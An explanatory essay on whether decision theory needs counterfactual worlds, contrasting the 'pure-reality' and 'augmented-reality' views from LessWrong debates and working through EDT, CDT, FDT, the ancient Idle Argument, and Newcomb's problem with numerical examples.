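# Do decisions need counterfactual worlds? Pure-reality and augmented-reality models of decision problems

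## Two ways to model a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. An agent is anything that acts on beliefs and preferences, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In most of the theory, the agent lists what it could do, works out what would result from each option, and takes the best. An old difficulty is that the agent will take only one of these options, and if the world is deterministic, the past has already determined which one. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about what the other options are, and about whether a theory of choice needs them.

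The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. Her two possible acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it. A state is something outside her control that affects the result, here rain or no rain. Each combination of an act and a state gives an outcome, and each outcome has a payoff, a number for how strongly she prefers it (decision theorists usually call it utility).

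| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

To get the expected payoff of an act, she multiplies each payoff in its row by the probability of the state and adds the results. Taking the umbrella comes to 5. Leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. If she minded the rain less, the three outcomes might be worth 4, 2 and 8 to her instead of 5, 0 and 10. She would still rank them the same way, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected payoff, 4.4 compared with 4.

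Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true and the walker takes her umbrella, she was always going to take it, and the bottom row of the table describes something that never happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) connects this to choice. A citizen's vote for one candidate hardly seems to be a choice unless she could have voted for the other had she wanted to, and determinism seems to rule that out. Some philosophers conclude that she could not have voted otherwise, and rethink choice and responsibility. Others look for a sense of "could" that is compatible with determinism. Decision theory has the narrower problem of what to write in the bottom row and why anyone should consult it.

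### Pure reality and augmented reality

The pure-reality view includes only the actual world, where the act and the outcome are both fixed and the act helps fix the outcome. Someone who takes this view makes a table of the payoffs that each kind of agent receives. On a day like this one, walkers who carry an umbrella get an average payoff of 5, and walkers who leave it behind get an average of 4. Each walker is one kind or the other, and she finds out which when she acts.

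On the augmented-reality view, the theorist adds constructed alternatives to the actual world. If the walker in fact takes her umbrella, the theorist builds a world in which the same walker leaves it, works out how her afternoon goes there, and compares that world with the actual one. The right act is the one in the best of the worlds compared. A constructed world is called a counterfactual because something happens in it that does not in fact happen. Philosophers also use the word for the "if she had" sentences that describe these worlds.

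In the umbrella case, the two views give the same numbers because carrying an umbrella neither changes the weather nor gives any evidence about it. The numbers can differ when an agent's circumstances are connected to the kind of agent it is.

Both camps use possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, but a world can be possible in two senses. Before the walker has decided, a world in which she leaves the umbrella is possible for all she knows. Once she has gone out with the umbrella, that world is possible only in the sense of being contrary to fact. Defenders of pure reality try to use only worlds that the agent cannot yet rule out, and much of the dispute is about whether they can do without worlds that are contrary to fact.

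### Where the terms come from

The names come from a 2021 exchange between two writers on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed decision theory. One side of the exchange had already appeared three years earlier in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, where shminux (2018) argued that physics leaves no room for agents who change the world by deciding to. On this account, people who feel they are making a decision are learning which possible world they live in. shminux compares the agent to a passenger in a car who keeps updating a map of the landscape ahead, and who guesses so well that she thinks she is driving. Quantum randomness limits how well she can guess but gives her no control over the car.

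On this picture, one lists the possible worlds, attaches a probability and a payoff to each, and sees what sort of agent does well. In one example, twins in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other twin with nothing. The usual table for this game has four cells, but shminux lists only two worlds, because the twins know that they reason in the same way and so there is no world in which one cooperates and the other defects. Cooperators do better, since they live in the world where each twin gets $1,000,000. shminux applies the same method to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to the choice it foresees.

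A commenter under the post objected that people decide things in the ordinary sense of the word, as do cats and driverless cars, and that real drivers steer real cars. shminux replied that physics contains no top-down causation, and that the more one knows about how a thing works, the less it looks like an agent. The objection seems fair against the image of the passenger, but it is much weaker against the method, since one can list worlds and payoffs whatever one calls what the agent does.

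Chris Leong drew the distinction in the form used here in March 2021. Leong called the world as it is, apart from anybody's description of it, "raw reality" or "pure reality". Constructing counterfactuals produces "augmented reality", and Leong held that only there can one speak of the agent having a choice. Raw reality supports at most a trivial decision problem, one whose description leaves only one act the agent can take. A later comment under *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* describes raw reality as the territory and augmented reality as the territory with counterfactuals added.

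shminux answered the 2021 post with a question. The pure-reality view seemed to work perfectly well by itself, since one can calculate which kind of agent ends up with which payoff and never mention a decision. What was the other view for? Leong replied that people need a way to say that act and outcome are both fixed, and a separate way to talk about the alternatives they add, and sketched two small functions to keep these apart. Leong also made a sharper point, that anyone who considers several possible pure realities has already brought in counterfactuals, because only one of them is true. This goes to the heart of the disagreement. shminux's list for the twins has two worlds on it, and at most one is actual. A defender of pure reality has to say that the list records only what the agent does not yet know, and that answer gets harder to give as the agent comes to know more.

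*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong, 2019) uses "raw counterfactual" for a fully consistent alternative world made by replacing parts of a causal model of the actual world. Because this alternative is constructed, it belongs to augmented reality, despite the word "raw".

### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Each way of thinking has a close relative in one of the two classic theories of choice under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage published in 1954 and Richard Jeffrey in 1965. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* compares them.

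Savage starts from states and outcomes and defines an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Going out without an umbrella is the function that assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable one to no rain. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, one can represent her as maximising expected payoff with a unique set of probabilities. The proof requires her to have preferences over all such functions, including those she could not perform. With two states and three outcomes there are nine functions, and the walker can perform two of them. One of the other seven gives her a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

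This problem gets worse when outcomes are described more carefully. Savage's axioms are plausible only if an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. For someone who enjoys lemonade more on hot days, "drinking lemonade in hot weather" has to be a separate outcome. But then some function assigns that outcome to the state in which the weather is cold. The philosopher John Broome calls the requirement that produces such combinations the Rectangular Field Assumption. Savage's model therefore includes not only acts the agent happens not to perform but also combinations that could not occur in any world. James Dreier has argued that this matters less than it seems to, but it is odd to require a rational agent to have preferences about such combinations.

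Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. One can think of a proposition as a set of worlds that are possible for all the agent knows. For example, "it rains" is the set of worlds in which it rains, and "I leave the umbrella" is the set in which she leaves it. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given the proposition. The agent's preferences cover only propositions to which she gives a probability above zero, so they exclude cold-weather lemonade in the heat.

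Jeffrey's theory is much closer to the pure-reality view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his agent seems to assess her own options from a third-person perspective, which it considers arguably a weakness. shminux would see it as an attraction. The theory also requires the agent to assign probabilities to her own acts. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that someone freely deciding whether to do something should not consult her beliefs about whether she will do it. If she assigns no probabilities to her acts, the conditional probabilities in Jeffrey's theory are undefined.

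### The evidential and causal formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes over Jeffrey's way of valuing acts. The agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. The EDT value of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) · u(*w*)

Here *w* is a possible world, Σ denotes the sum over all possible worlds, and u(*w*) is the agent's payoff in *w*. P(*w* | *a*) is the probability that *w* is the actual world given that the agent performs *a*. It equals the probability of *w* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*.

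Causal decision theory (CDT) directs the agent to the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The CDT value is

U(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*)

Now the sum is over states *s* that the act does not causally influence, each specific enough that *s* and *a* together determine the payoff. P(*s*) is the agent's probability for *s*, not conditional on her act, and u(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of doing *a* in *s*.

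The formulas give different results in a version of the prisoner's dilemma from Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Two prisoners each confess or stay silent. They serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. One prisoner cares only about her own sentence and is 80% confident that her partner, who is much like her, will choose whatever she chooses.

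- By the EDT formula, confessing is worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, and silence is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4. She should stay silent.
- By the CDT formula, her partner's choice is a state she cannot influence. If *q* is her probability that the partner confesses, then confessing is worth −5*q* and silence is worth −1 − 7*q*. Confessing is better by 1 + 2*q*, whatever *q* is.

Defenders of CDT say that silence here is evidence of a short sentence but doesn't cause one. Defenders of EDT can point out that their formula needs only conditional probability, whereas CDT relies on causation, and philosophers have never agreed on what causation is.

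The counterfactuals in CDT are easy to miss in the formula above, but other versions make them explicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 to use the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do *a*, then *s* would obtain", and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper built on this in 1978. David Lewis's 1981 version puts the causal information into the states, so that each state specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts. Brian Hedden has suggested renaming the theory "counterfactual decision theory", though not everyone thinks the change is necessary. CDT is clearly an augmented-reality model. EDT is closer to pure reality, but shminux does not endorse it, and complains that agents using EDT or its rivals get stuck reasoning about their own reasoning when they could be counting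 worlds.

One of those rivals is functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. Two processes can depend on each other because they involve the same calculation, with or without a causal link between them. If the prisoner's partner reasons by the same procedure, their answers move together, and FDT favours silence. If the two are merely alike in background and temperament, and no shared calculation explains the match, FDT doesn't give her that reason for silence. FDT also requires a more demanding counterfactual, about what a calculation yields. As Leong points out, the agent has to suppose that her procedure returns one answer on a given input when in fact it returns another.

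### Changing the act or changing the past

Anyone who builds a counterfactual has to decide how much of the actual world to change. Suppose the walker always uses the morning forecast to decide whether to take her umbrella. Today the forecast was for rain, she took her umbrella, and it rained. How would the walk have gone if she had left the umbrella at home?

One method is intervention, which changes the act and leaves everything the act does not cause as it was. The forecast is still for rain and the rain still falls, but she goes out without the umbrella, against her habit, and gets wet, so her payoff is 0. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* describes intervention using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One changes the value at one point in the graph, then recomputes everything downstream of it. *Causal decision theories* has a more physical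 version, in which one takes the universe at the moment of the act, changes only the act, and runs the laws of physics forward.

A backtracking counterfactual changes the past as well as the act, so that the different act has a normal history. This walker leaves her umbrella at home only when the forecast is dry. So in the world where she left it, the forecast was dry and the day very likely was too, which gives her a payoff of 10.

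The two methods give different answers to the same question, 0 and 10. Intervention is plainly the better guide here, since she had read the forecast and leaving an umbrella in the hall does not change the weather. But if determinism is true, it is strange to imagine a world in which a person who always follows the forecast suddenly ignores it, with nothing in her history to explain why. Leong calls such worlds inconsistent and regards intervention as a useful approximation. It fails when giving the act a proper history would change something the problem depends on, such as what a predictor foresaw. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, describes a problem for standard theories of counterfactuals under deterministic laws. Their defenders must deny either that the laws would have held had you chosen differently, or that the initial conditions of the universe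 would have been the same. Gallow proposes a new account of such conditionals to keep both claims.

The reason for taking on this trouble is practical. *Decision theory*, an earlier post on LessWrong, argues that an agent that picks the act with the best expected consequences has to work out the consequences of each possible act, even though it will perform only one. The pure-reality reply is that a table of kinds of agents and their payoffs already contains the comparison. Each of the decision problems that follow tests the two views in a different way.

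## The student and the exam: does a fixed future make studying pointless?

A student has an exam tomorrow and would like to spend today at the beach. She believes in determinism, and reasons as follows:

1. The past has already settled whether I will pass or fail.
2. If it has settled that I will pass, I will pass whether or not I study.
3. If it has settled that I will fail, I will fail whether or not I study.
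4. So studying makes no difference to the result, and since the beach is more fun, I should go to the beach.

Leong used this student to introduce the two views, and similar students appear elsewhere in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its entry on causal decision theory with a student who thinks studying is wasted effort whether or not he will pass. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student puts the same reasoning into a table and finds that not studying is the better act in both columns.

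| | The student is going to pass | The student is going to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study | a pass after a dull day | a fail after a dull day |
| Don't study | a pass after an enjoyable day | a fail after an enjoyable day |

According to the textbook, the reasoning fails because the columns of such a table must be independent of the acts, and passing an exam is not independent of studying for it.

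The same point applies to the numbered argument, even if determinism is true. Suppose the past has settled that the student will pass. It follows that she will pass, but not that she will pass whether or not she studies. If determinism is true, the past has also settled whether she studies, and she may pass because she studies. "Whether or not she studies" covers two cases, one of which is contrary to fact. If she in fact studies and passes, the contrary-to-fact case is one in which she spends the day at the beach instead. She assumes that she would still pass in that case, but determinism gives her no reason to assume this. She holds the result fixed while letting the act vary, whereas the pure-reality view fixes both and the augmented-reality view lets the result vary with the act.

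Suppose 90% of students who study pass and 20% of those who go to the beach pass, and that a pass is worth 10 and a day at the beach is worth 3. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the beach has 0.2 × 10 + 3 = 5. If the student thinks there is a 30% chance that she will study, her overall chance of passing is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The fatalist mistake is to use this 41% for both options, which makes studying worth 4.1 and the beach 7.1. The beach then comes out ahead by 3, the value of the day out, however much studying helps. EDT avoids the mistake because studying is evidence of passing, and CDT avoids it because studying helps to cause passing.

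### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the Idle Argument (in Greek, *argos logos*), because anyone who accepted it would do nothing all their life. Cicero, in *de Fato* ("On Fate", 44 BC), gives a version about a sick man. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, he won't recover whether or not he calls one, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero adds that the argument can be made without fate, as long as the sentence "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. The student could therefore drop determinism and start from the weaker claim that there is already a fact about how she will do.

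Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, held that everything happens by fate, so he needed an answer. He distinguished simple events, which are fated whatever else happens, from "confatal" ones, which are fated together with the events they depend on. If Socrates' death on a certain day is a simple event, he will die that day whatever he does. But Laius will beget Oedipus only if he sleeps with his wife, and Milo will wrestle at Olympia only if he has an opponent. Similarly, the patient who is fated to recover is also fated to call the doctor. The student is fated either to study and pass or to go to the beach and fail.

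This seems right, but it doesn't mean that studying always helps. Chrysippus left room for simple events, and some exam results are like that. A student who already knows the material perfectly will pass either way, so another day of study is pointless for her. Students can't work out from determinism alone which sort of exam they face. They need to know how results vary with studying, as in the 90% and 20% figures above.

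Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, rejected this way of arguing and preferred a plainer one. He argued that if everything happens through earlier causes, then all causes are bound together, everything happens by necessity, and nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. This worry differs from the student's. She might agree that studying helps and still doubt that it is up to her whether she studies, and the reply about confatal events does not address that doubt.

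### Choosing inside a deterministic machine

In *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2006) tries to answer both worries. He sketches computational models of choice, and of reasoning about what would happen if one did this or that, to show that choice and such reasoning can exist in a purely mechanical universe. Clark, in a review of the book also titled *Good and Real*, remarks that people who hear that they are fully caused creatures often take this for fatalism.

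Drescher explained the central idea in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. In his example, a computer program runs a virtual world. The program specifies how the world starts and how to calculate everything that happens next, so events can unfold in only one way. An agent in this world stands between some fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It prefers the fruit, so it moves right. For Drescher, choosing consists of this calculation. Objecting that no choice occurred because the program had already settled the result is like objecting that nobody added up a column of numbers because the sum was already settled.

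He also argues that the calculation is useful, because an agent that runs it will get more fruit than one that moves at random or one that stands still on the grounds that nothing can be changed. Engineers who wanted agents to reach their goals would build the calculation in, and natural selection would favour creatures that had it.

The agent never walks off the cliff, partly because it considered what would happen if it did. So in Drescher's account, a counterfactual helps produce the actual act. This is good evidence that agents use counterfactuals when they choose, but it doesn't show that the world contains any. The agent's reasoning is an ordinary event in the one actual history, and the fall exists only in the agent's model. shminux could accept all of this, because *Decisions are not about changing the world* describes counterfactuals as models in an observer's mind.

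Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* treats the word "could" in a similar way. A simple planning program labels its basic actions as reachable, then does the same for whatever those actions lead to. If you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, you can break the window. Without these labels, the program would have no possibilities to search through. On this account, people who hear that the world is deterministic take it to mean that every action but one is impossible. If a planner labeled all but one of its actions impossible before it finished searching, it would have no alternatives to compare.

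Drescher also makes a stronger claim than the exam example needs. Let P be true of a past state of the universe if the laws of physics lead from that state to his right hand being raised a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, then P was true of the state a billion years ago. Raising his hand doesn't change or cause that state, but he claims to have exactly as much choice about whether P was true as about whether to raise his hand, since both were settled long ago. Someone could accept the fruit and cliff examples without accepting this claim. Whether it holds depends on what "would be the case if" means, and Drescher says that he has no precise theory of that.

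### One world or two

In 2021, Leong sketched two functions for shminux, each returning a set of worlds. The pure function's set contains one world, either "study and pass" or "beach and fail", but we do not know which. The augmented function's set contains both.

Next, Leong supposes a procedure that goes through a set of worlds and picks the best. One has to run it on the augmented set. On the pure set it has only one candidate, so it would pick "beach and fail" as readily as "study and pass", depending on which happened to be actual. (This is a trivial decision problem, and such problems return with the transparent boxes.)

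The functions also show where the student goes wrong. She may be right that the pure set of outcomes contains only "pass", but she reasons as if the augmented set also contained only "pass". If it did, what she does wouldn't matter. However, the augmented set also contains a failure, in the world where she goes to the beach.

shminux replied that the augmented function ought to return each world together with its probability, and that one can then calculate expected payoffs and needs nothing else. With the invented numbers, and the student's 30% guess that she will study, the list is:

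| World | Probability | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study and pass | 0.27 | 10 |
| Study and fail | 0.03 | 0 |
| Beach and pass | 0.14 | 13 |
| Beach and fail | 0.56 | 3 |

To get the average payoff for students who study, we multiply each payoff in the first two rows by its probability, add the results, and divide by the rows' total probability. This gives (0.27 × 10 + 0.03 × 0) / 0.30 = 9. The same calculation for students who don't study, using the other two rows, gives (0.14 × 13 + 0.56 × 3) / 0.70 = 5. The student's guess about whether she will study doesn't affect these averages, which would still be 9 and 5 if she had thought it 80% likely instead of 30%.

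So shminux's list, like Leong's augmented set, contains worlds with different acts, and a procedure can pick the best one from it. They still disagree about whether such a list already contains counterfactuals or, as shminux holds, only records what the observer cannot yet rule out.

### Is not knowing what she will do enough?

Shminux's reading works in this case. Before the student decides, she does not know whether she will study, so both kinds of world are possible as far as she knows. She can fill in both parts of the table from what she knows about other students, without supposing anything she believes is false.

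The LessWrong post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* (2025) defends the same approach for beliefs about one's own future acts, which some people think are special because the believer makes them true. It compares "I will go to the beach this evening" with "it will rain this evening" and with "snow is white", as believed by someone from the tropics who has never seen snow and is on a plane to Murmansk. In each case there is a fact that the person doesn't know but will learn in a few hours, and until then she can assign a probability. One's own acts are part of reality, as rain and snow are. Believing that one will go to the beach also doesn't guarantee going, since a tsunami may close the beach, or one may catch a cold or not feel like it when evening comes.

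The usual objection is that the belief is circular, because believing that I will go makes me go. The post replies that I believe I will go because I have already decided to.

But the comparison with rain also shows that being unsure of something does not make it an option. The student does not know whether it will rain or which questions will be on the exam, and she cannot choose either. If everything she was unsure of were an option, she could "choose" an easy exam on the grounds that students who get easy exams do well. Her list of worlds has to mark which differences between them result from her decision. The post does little to explain this, because its main claim is that beliefs about one's own acts are nothing special.

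A commenter under the post suggested that the difference might be whether the outcome depends on the decision in the way one calculation depends on another. Let F be a long calculation whose result nobody knows yet, and let G be the calculation that adds 10 to the result of F. Suppose F comes to 5, so G comes to 15. The result of G clearly depends on the result of F in one sense, even though it is odd to say that the number 15 depends on the number 5. If F is a person making a decision and G calculates what follows, the outcome depends on the decision in the same sense, even if both are fixed. Unlike the rain, the student's exam result depends on her decision in this way.

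This account explains well why studying matters in a deterministic world, but it relies on more than ignorance. To say that G depends on F is to say what G would be for other values of F, including values that F does not have. While nobody has finished the calculation, a defender of pure reality can read this as a claim about values that are still possible for all anyone knows. That reading fails once the student is certain of her act. If she gives studying a probability of zero, dividing by the total probability of the studying worlds means dividing by zero, so she has no number for studying to compare with the one for the beach. Ordinary students are never quite that sure, but agents that can deduce their own act might be. The five-and-ten problem deals with such agents.

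The same gap appears after the exam. Suppose she went to the beach and failed, and her teacher tells her that she would have passed if she had studied. Both of them know that she didn't study. A defender of pure reality can replace the teacher's claim about her with the claim that most students like her who study do pass. That claim is as useful for planning the next exam, but it is about other students.

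### Describing and recommending

shminux has a more radical way of avoiding the demand for options, which is to say which students pass and leave it there. When Jessica Taylor, who works on formal theories of agents, pressed him under *Decisions are not about changing the world* on how an agent would list the worlds, he answered that listing them is descriptive and not prescriptive, and that he was not proposing a decision theory at all. Taylor had taken him to be recommending a way of making decisions, and concluded that they were interested in different problems. Taylor wanted algorithms that choose well in many kinds of situation.

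Another commenter pressed the point, noting that shminux's post takes up questions of the form "Should the agent do this?" and that people generally read answers to such questions as advice. The post also says that the twins in the prisoner's dilemma would probably be smart enough to cooperate, at least after reading it. shminux replied that it may feel like recommending, but nothing physical corresponds to picking one of the possible worlds. He said that "smart" was a description of the twins, and that he respects Forrest Gumps no less than Einsteins. The commenter asked whether he had no hope that someone would read the post and cooperate because of it.

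The objection is fair to shminux's post, in which he also says that the model "lets us make better decisions" and admits the irony. But it does not show that his position is inconsistent. He can regard the post, the reading of it and the cooperation that follows as three events in one fixed history. A table of pass rates can cause a student to study, just as a forecast can cause someone to take an umbrella. The position does not explain how this happens. Something in the student has to get from "students who study do better" to studying, and that step compares two acts, one of which she will not perform. One can describe students from outside without mentioning the step, but anyone who wants to build such a student, or to be one, has to say what the step does, which is what interested Taylor and Drescher.

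Advice raises a further difficulty, because "ought" seems to imply "can". In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz gives the example of Jones, who is lost in the woods with a map on his phone. Once we learn that the battery is dead, it would be absurd to insist that he should consult the map. So if the student should study but will in fact go to the beach, she can do something that she will not do. Schwarz also points out that we evaluate an option by reasoning forward from the imagined choice and ignoring what would have led to it, although we know that choices have causes. For example, Jack can take the bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody tells him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich. Schwarz thinks the picture of agency behind this habit seems crazy when stated openly but is almost correct.

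### Options at the level of persons

List (2019), in *The naturalistic case for free will part 3*, argues that the student can, in a sense, do either thing even though physics allows only one, because whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which one describes it.

List's argument uses a toy system that passes through six moments. At the level of exact physical states, its histories never branch, so the first state fixes all the later ones. He then groups the exact states into coarser ones, with up to three exact states in each group. Temperature is an example of a coarse state, since many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. A belief or a desire may be another, since different patterns of neurons could realise it. The histories branch when they are described using only the coarse states, because the same coarse state can lead to different successors depending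 on which exact state the system is in.

For the student, suppose that two exact physical states, *a* and *b*, both count as "undecided, with an exam tomorrow". Under the laws of physics, *a* leads to a state that counts as studying, and *b* to one that counts as going to the beach. Only one future is physically possible from each state, but both futures are possible at the level of psychology, where the student is described only as "undecided".

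An obvious objection is that this is ignorance again, since we would know what she was going to do if we knew whether she was in *a* or *b*. List replies that this only repeats that the system is deterministic at the physical level, which he had granted. Indeterminism at the coarse level means that the coarse state does not fix the later coarse states, and that remains true whatever anyone knows about *a* and *b*. He adds that we should take a science's descriptions as real if its explanations cannot do without them, and that there may not be a bottom level that could settle the matter. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is coherent, though hypothetical. Branching also does not make the student's act random. List argues that in the human sciences it means that more than one option is available, and she may choose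 among them for good reasons.

Taylor offered shminux a precise condition for two such levels to fit together. Let *t*(*l*) be the physical state that follows the physical state *l*. Let *f*(*l*) be the coarse description of *l*, and let *T*(*h*) be the set of coarse states that the coarse theory allows to follow the coarse state *h*. The two theories are compatible if, for every physical state *l*,

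*f*(*t*(*l*)) ∈ *T*(*f*(*l*))

In words, the coarse description of the next physical state must be among the next states that the coarse theory allowed. If *T*(undecided) contains both studying and the beach, the condition holds for *a* and for *b*. If it contained only studying, *b* would violate the condition. When the condition holds, Taylor is comfortable calling the coarse states real and saying that they cause one another. The student's decision can then cause her to pass without interfering with the underlying physics.

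However, the condition requires only that the coarse theory not rule out anything that happens, so a theory on which an undecided student might study, go to the beach or turn into a swan would also satisfy it. List's construction is stricter, because it includes a branch only if some exact state leads there. An account of options needs that requirement too, or it will imply that the student has abilities that no physical state could give her.

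shminux had no quarrel with Taylor's condition. Physicists use theories of this kind all the time, as when they say that compressing a gas heats it, and he was willing to treat decision theory as another. What he rejected was the idea that a single physical state could lead to more than one coarse state, which is what he takes free choice to require. Taylor agreed that it could not.

That agreement limits how much the argument from levels can help the student. She will study if she is in state *a* and go to the beach if she is in *b*. "I could go to the beach" is true of her at the psychological level because the description there does not distinguish *a* from *b*. That description includes the same two options under either of two interpretations. The first is to construct a world in which she goes, which requires putting her in *b* and, under deterministic laws, giving her a slightly different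 past. The second, which is shminux's and which List rejects, is that nobody knows whether she is in *a* or *b*.

The number of branches can also shrink. List concedes that if our best theories of human behaviour turned out to be deterministic, they would refute the kind of free will he defends. A theory that included the student's habits and how she prepared for every earlier exam, as well as the fact that she is undecided, might leave her only one branch and still be a theory about a person.

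## Newcomb's problem: sorting agents by what they receive

Studying helps cause the student to pass, so EDT and CDT agree that the student should study. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, where an act is correlated with a large payoff that it does not cause. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor with a very good record, which writers on LessWrong usually call Omega, studied her and predicted what she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, but nothing she does now will change what is in the opaque box.

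Suppose the predictor foresees any agent's choice correctly with probability *p*. One-boxers find the million with probability *p*, so on average they get

*p* × $1,000,000

Two-boxers always get the $1,000, and they find the million only when the predictor is wrong about them. On average they get

$1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

| Accuracy *p* | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
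| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers receive more on average when *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) gives a more general condition, under which EDT recommends one-boxing if the opaque box is more likely to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by more than 0.001. This margin is the ratio of the $1,000 in the clear box to the $1,000,000 that may be in the opaque one.

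The predictor's accuracy has to hold for each kind of agent separately. Imagine a predictor that always predicts one-boxing, in a town where 90% of people one-box. It is right 90% of the time, but it fills the box for everyone, so two-boxers leave with $1,001,000.

Newcomb's problem is the strongest case for the pure-reality view. With a perfect predictor, shminux lists two worlds, one with a one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 and one with a two-boxer who gets $1,000. *Decisions are not about changing the world* points out that a two-boxer wins in no possible world. This answer requires no theory of causation and no view about what anyone would have done.

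The CDT formula instead favours two-boxing. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, whatever she does. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation defending CDT, Lu notes that the agent doesn't have to settle on a value for *q*, because two-boxing is worth more for every value. Philosophers remain divided. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, and many of the rest said they did not know the problem well enough to answer.

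### What the rows of the table stand for

Leong held that anyone who lists several possible pure realities is already using counterfactuals, because only one of those realities is true. Whether this is right depends on what the one-boxers and two-boxers in the table are.

The one-boxers and two-boxers could be different people in the actual world. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines two agents who face the boxes every month. Eva always one-boxes and Casey always two-boxes, and after many months Eva is far richer. All of these games took place, so Leong's point does not apply to a record of them. But the record is about Eva and Casey, and a new player still has to work out what it means for her. There may also be no record to use. If nobody has ever two-boxed, there are no two-boxers to average over, yet decision theorists still fill in the row for two-boxing. Wells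 says that nobody needs to check whether one-boxers end up richer, because it follows from the description of the problem. The figures therefore come from a rule that covers players who may never exist.

We can sort even a full record in more than one way. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers have faced a predictor that correctly predicted the choices of 99% of each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
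| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxers | 990 players get $1,000,000 | 10 players get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 players get $1,001,000 | 990 players get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers did better by $1,000 both among players with a full box and among players with an empty one. Yet one-boxers did better overall, by $979,000 on average. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A defender of pure reality therefore needs a reason to sort players by act alone. A natural reason is that a player can tell what she is choosing but not whether her box is full. Defenders of CDT reply that she doesn't need to know, since two-boxing pays more either way.

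If the predictor is perfect, however, nobody one-boxes with an empty box or two-boxes with a full one, so the record contains only rich one-boxers and poor two-boxers. To say that two-boxing pays more whatever is in the box, we have to imagine players who don't appear in the record.

shminux does not rely on records. For him, both worlds are possible because the agent hasn't yet learned which of them she lives in. Jessica Taylor asked him how one constructs a world where "I am the type of person who one-boxes", and he answered that you watch yourself work through the problem and so find out. Leong's point is true of this list but proves little. One of the two worlds is contrary to fact, but the agent doesn't know which, and she treats each as a candidate for the truth. A detective with two suspects does the same, and nobody would say that the detective is reasoning about counterfactuals,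 although one of the two stories is false. Leong comes close to granting this in the 2021 exchange, by remarking that people typically don't know which world is the factual one.

As with the student, this use of the list fails once the agent is certain what she will do. Lewis holds that, by the EDT standard, a subject who is certain she will take both boxes no longer has a decision to make. He argues that anyone still deliberating must be unsure of her beliefs, her desires or the standard of rationality she will follow.

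Taylor raised another limit, which is that worlds are easy to list when somebody has already specified what each type of agent will receive, but in the real world, often nobody has. Newcomb's problem includes this specification, which is partly why the pure-reality view handles it so smoothly.

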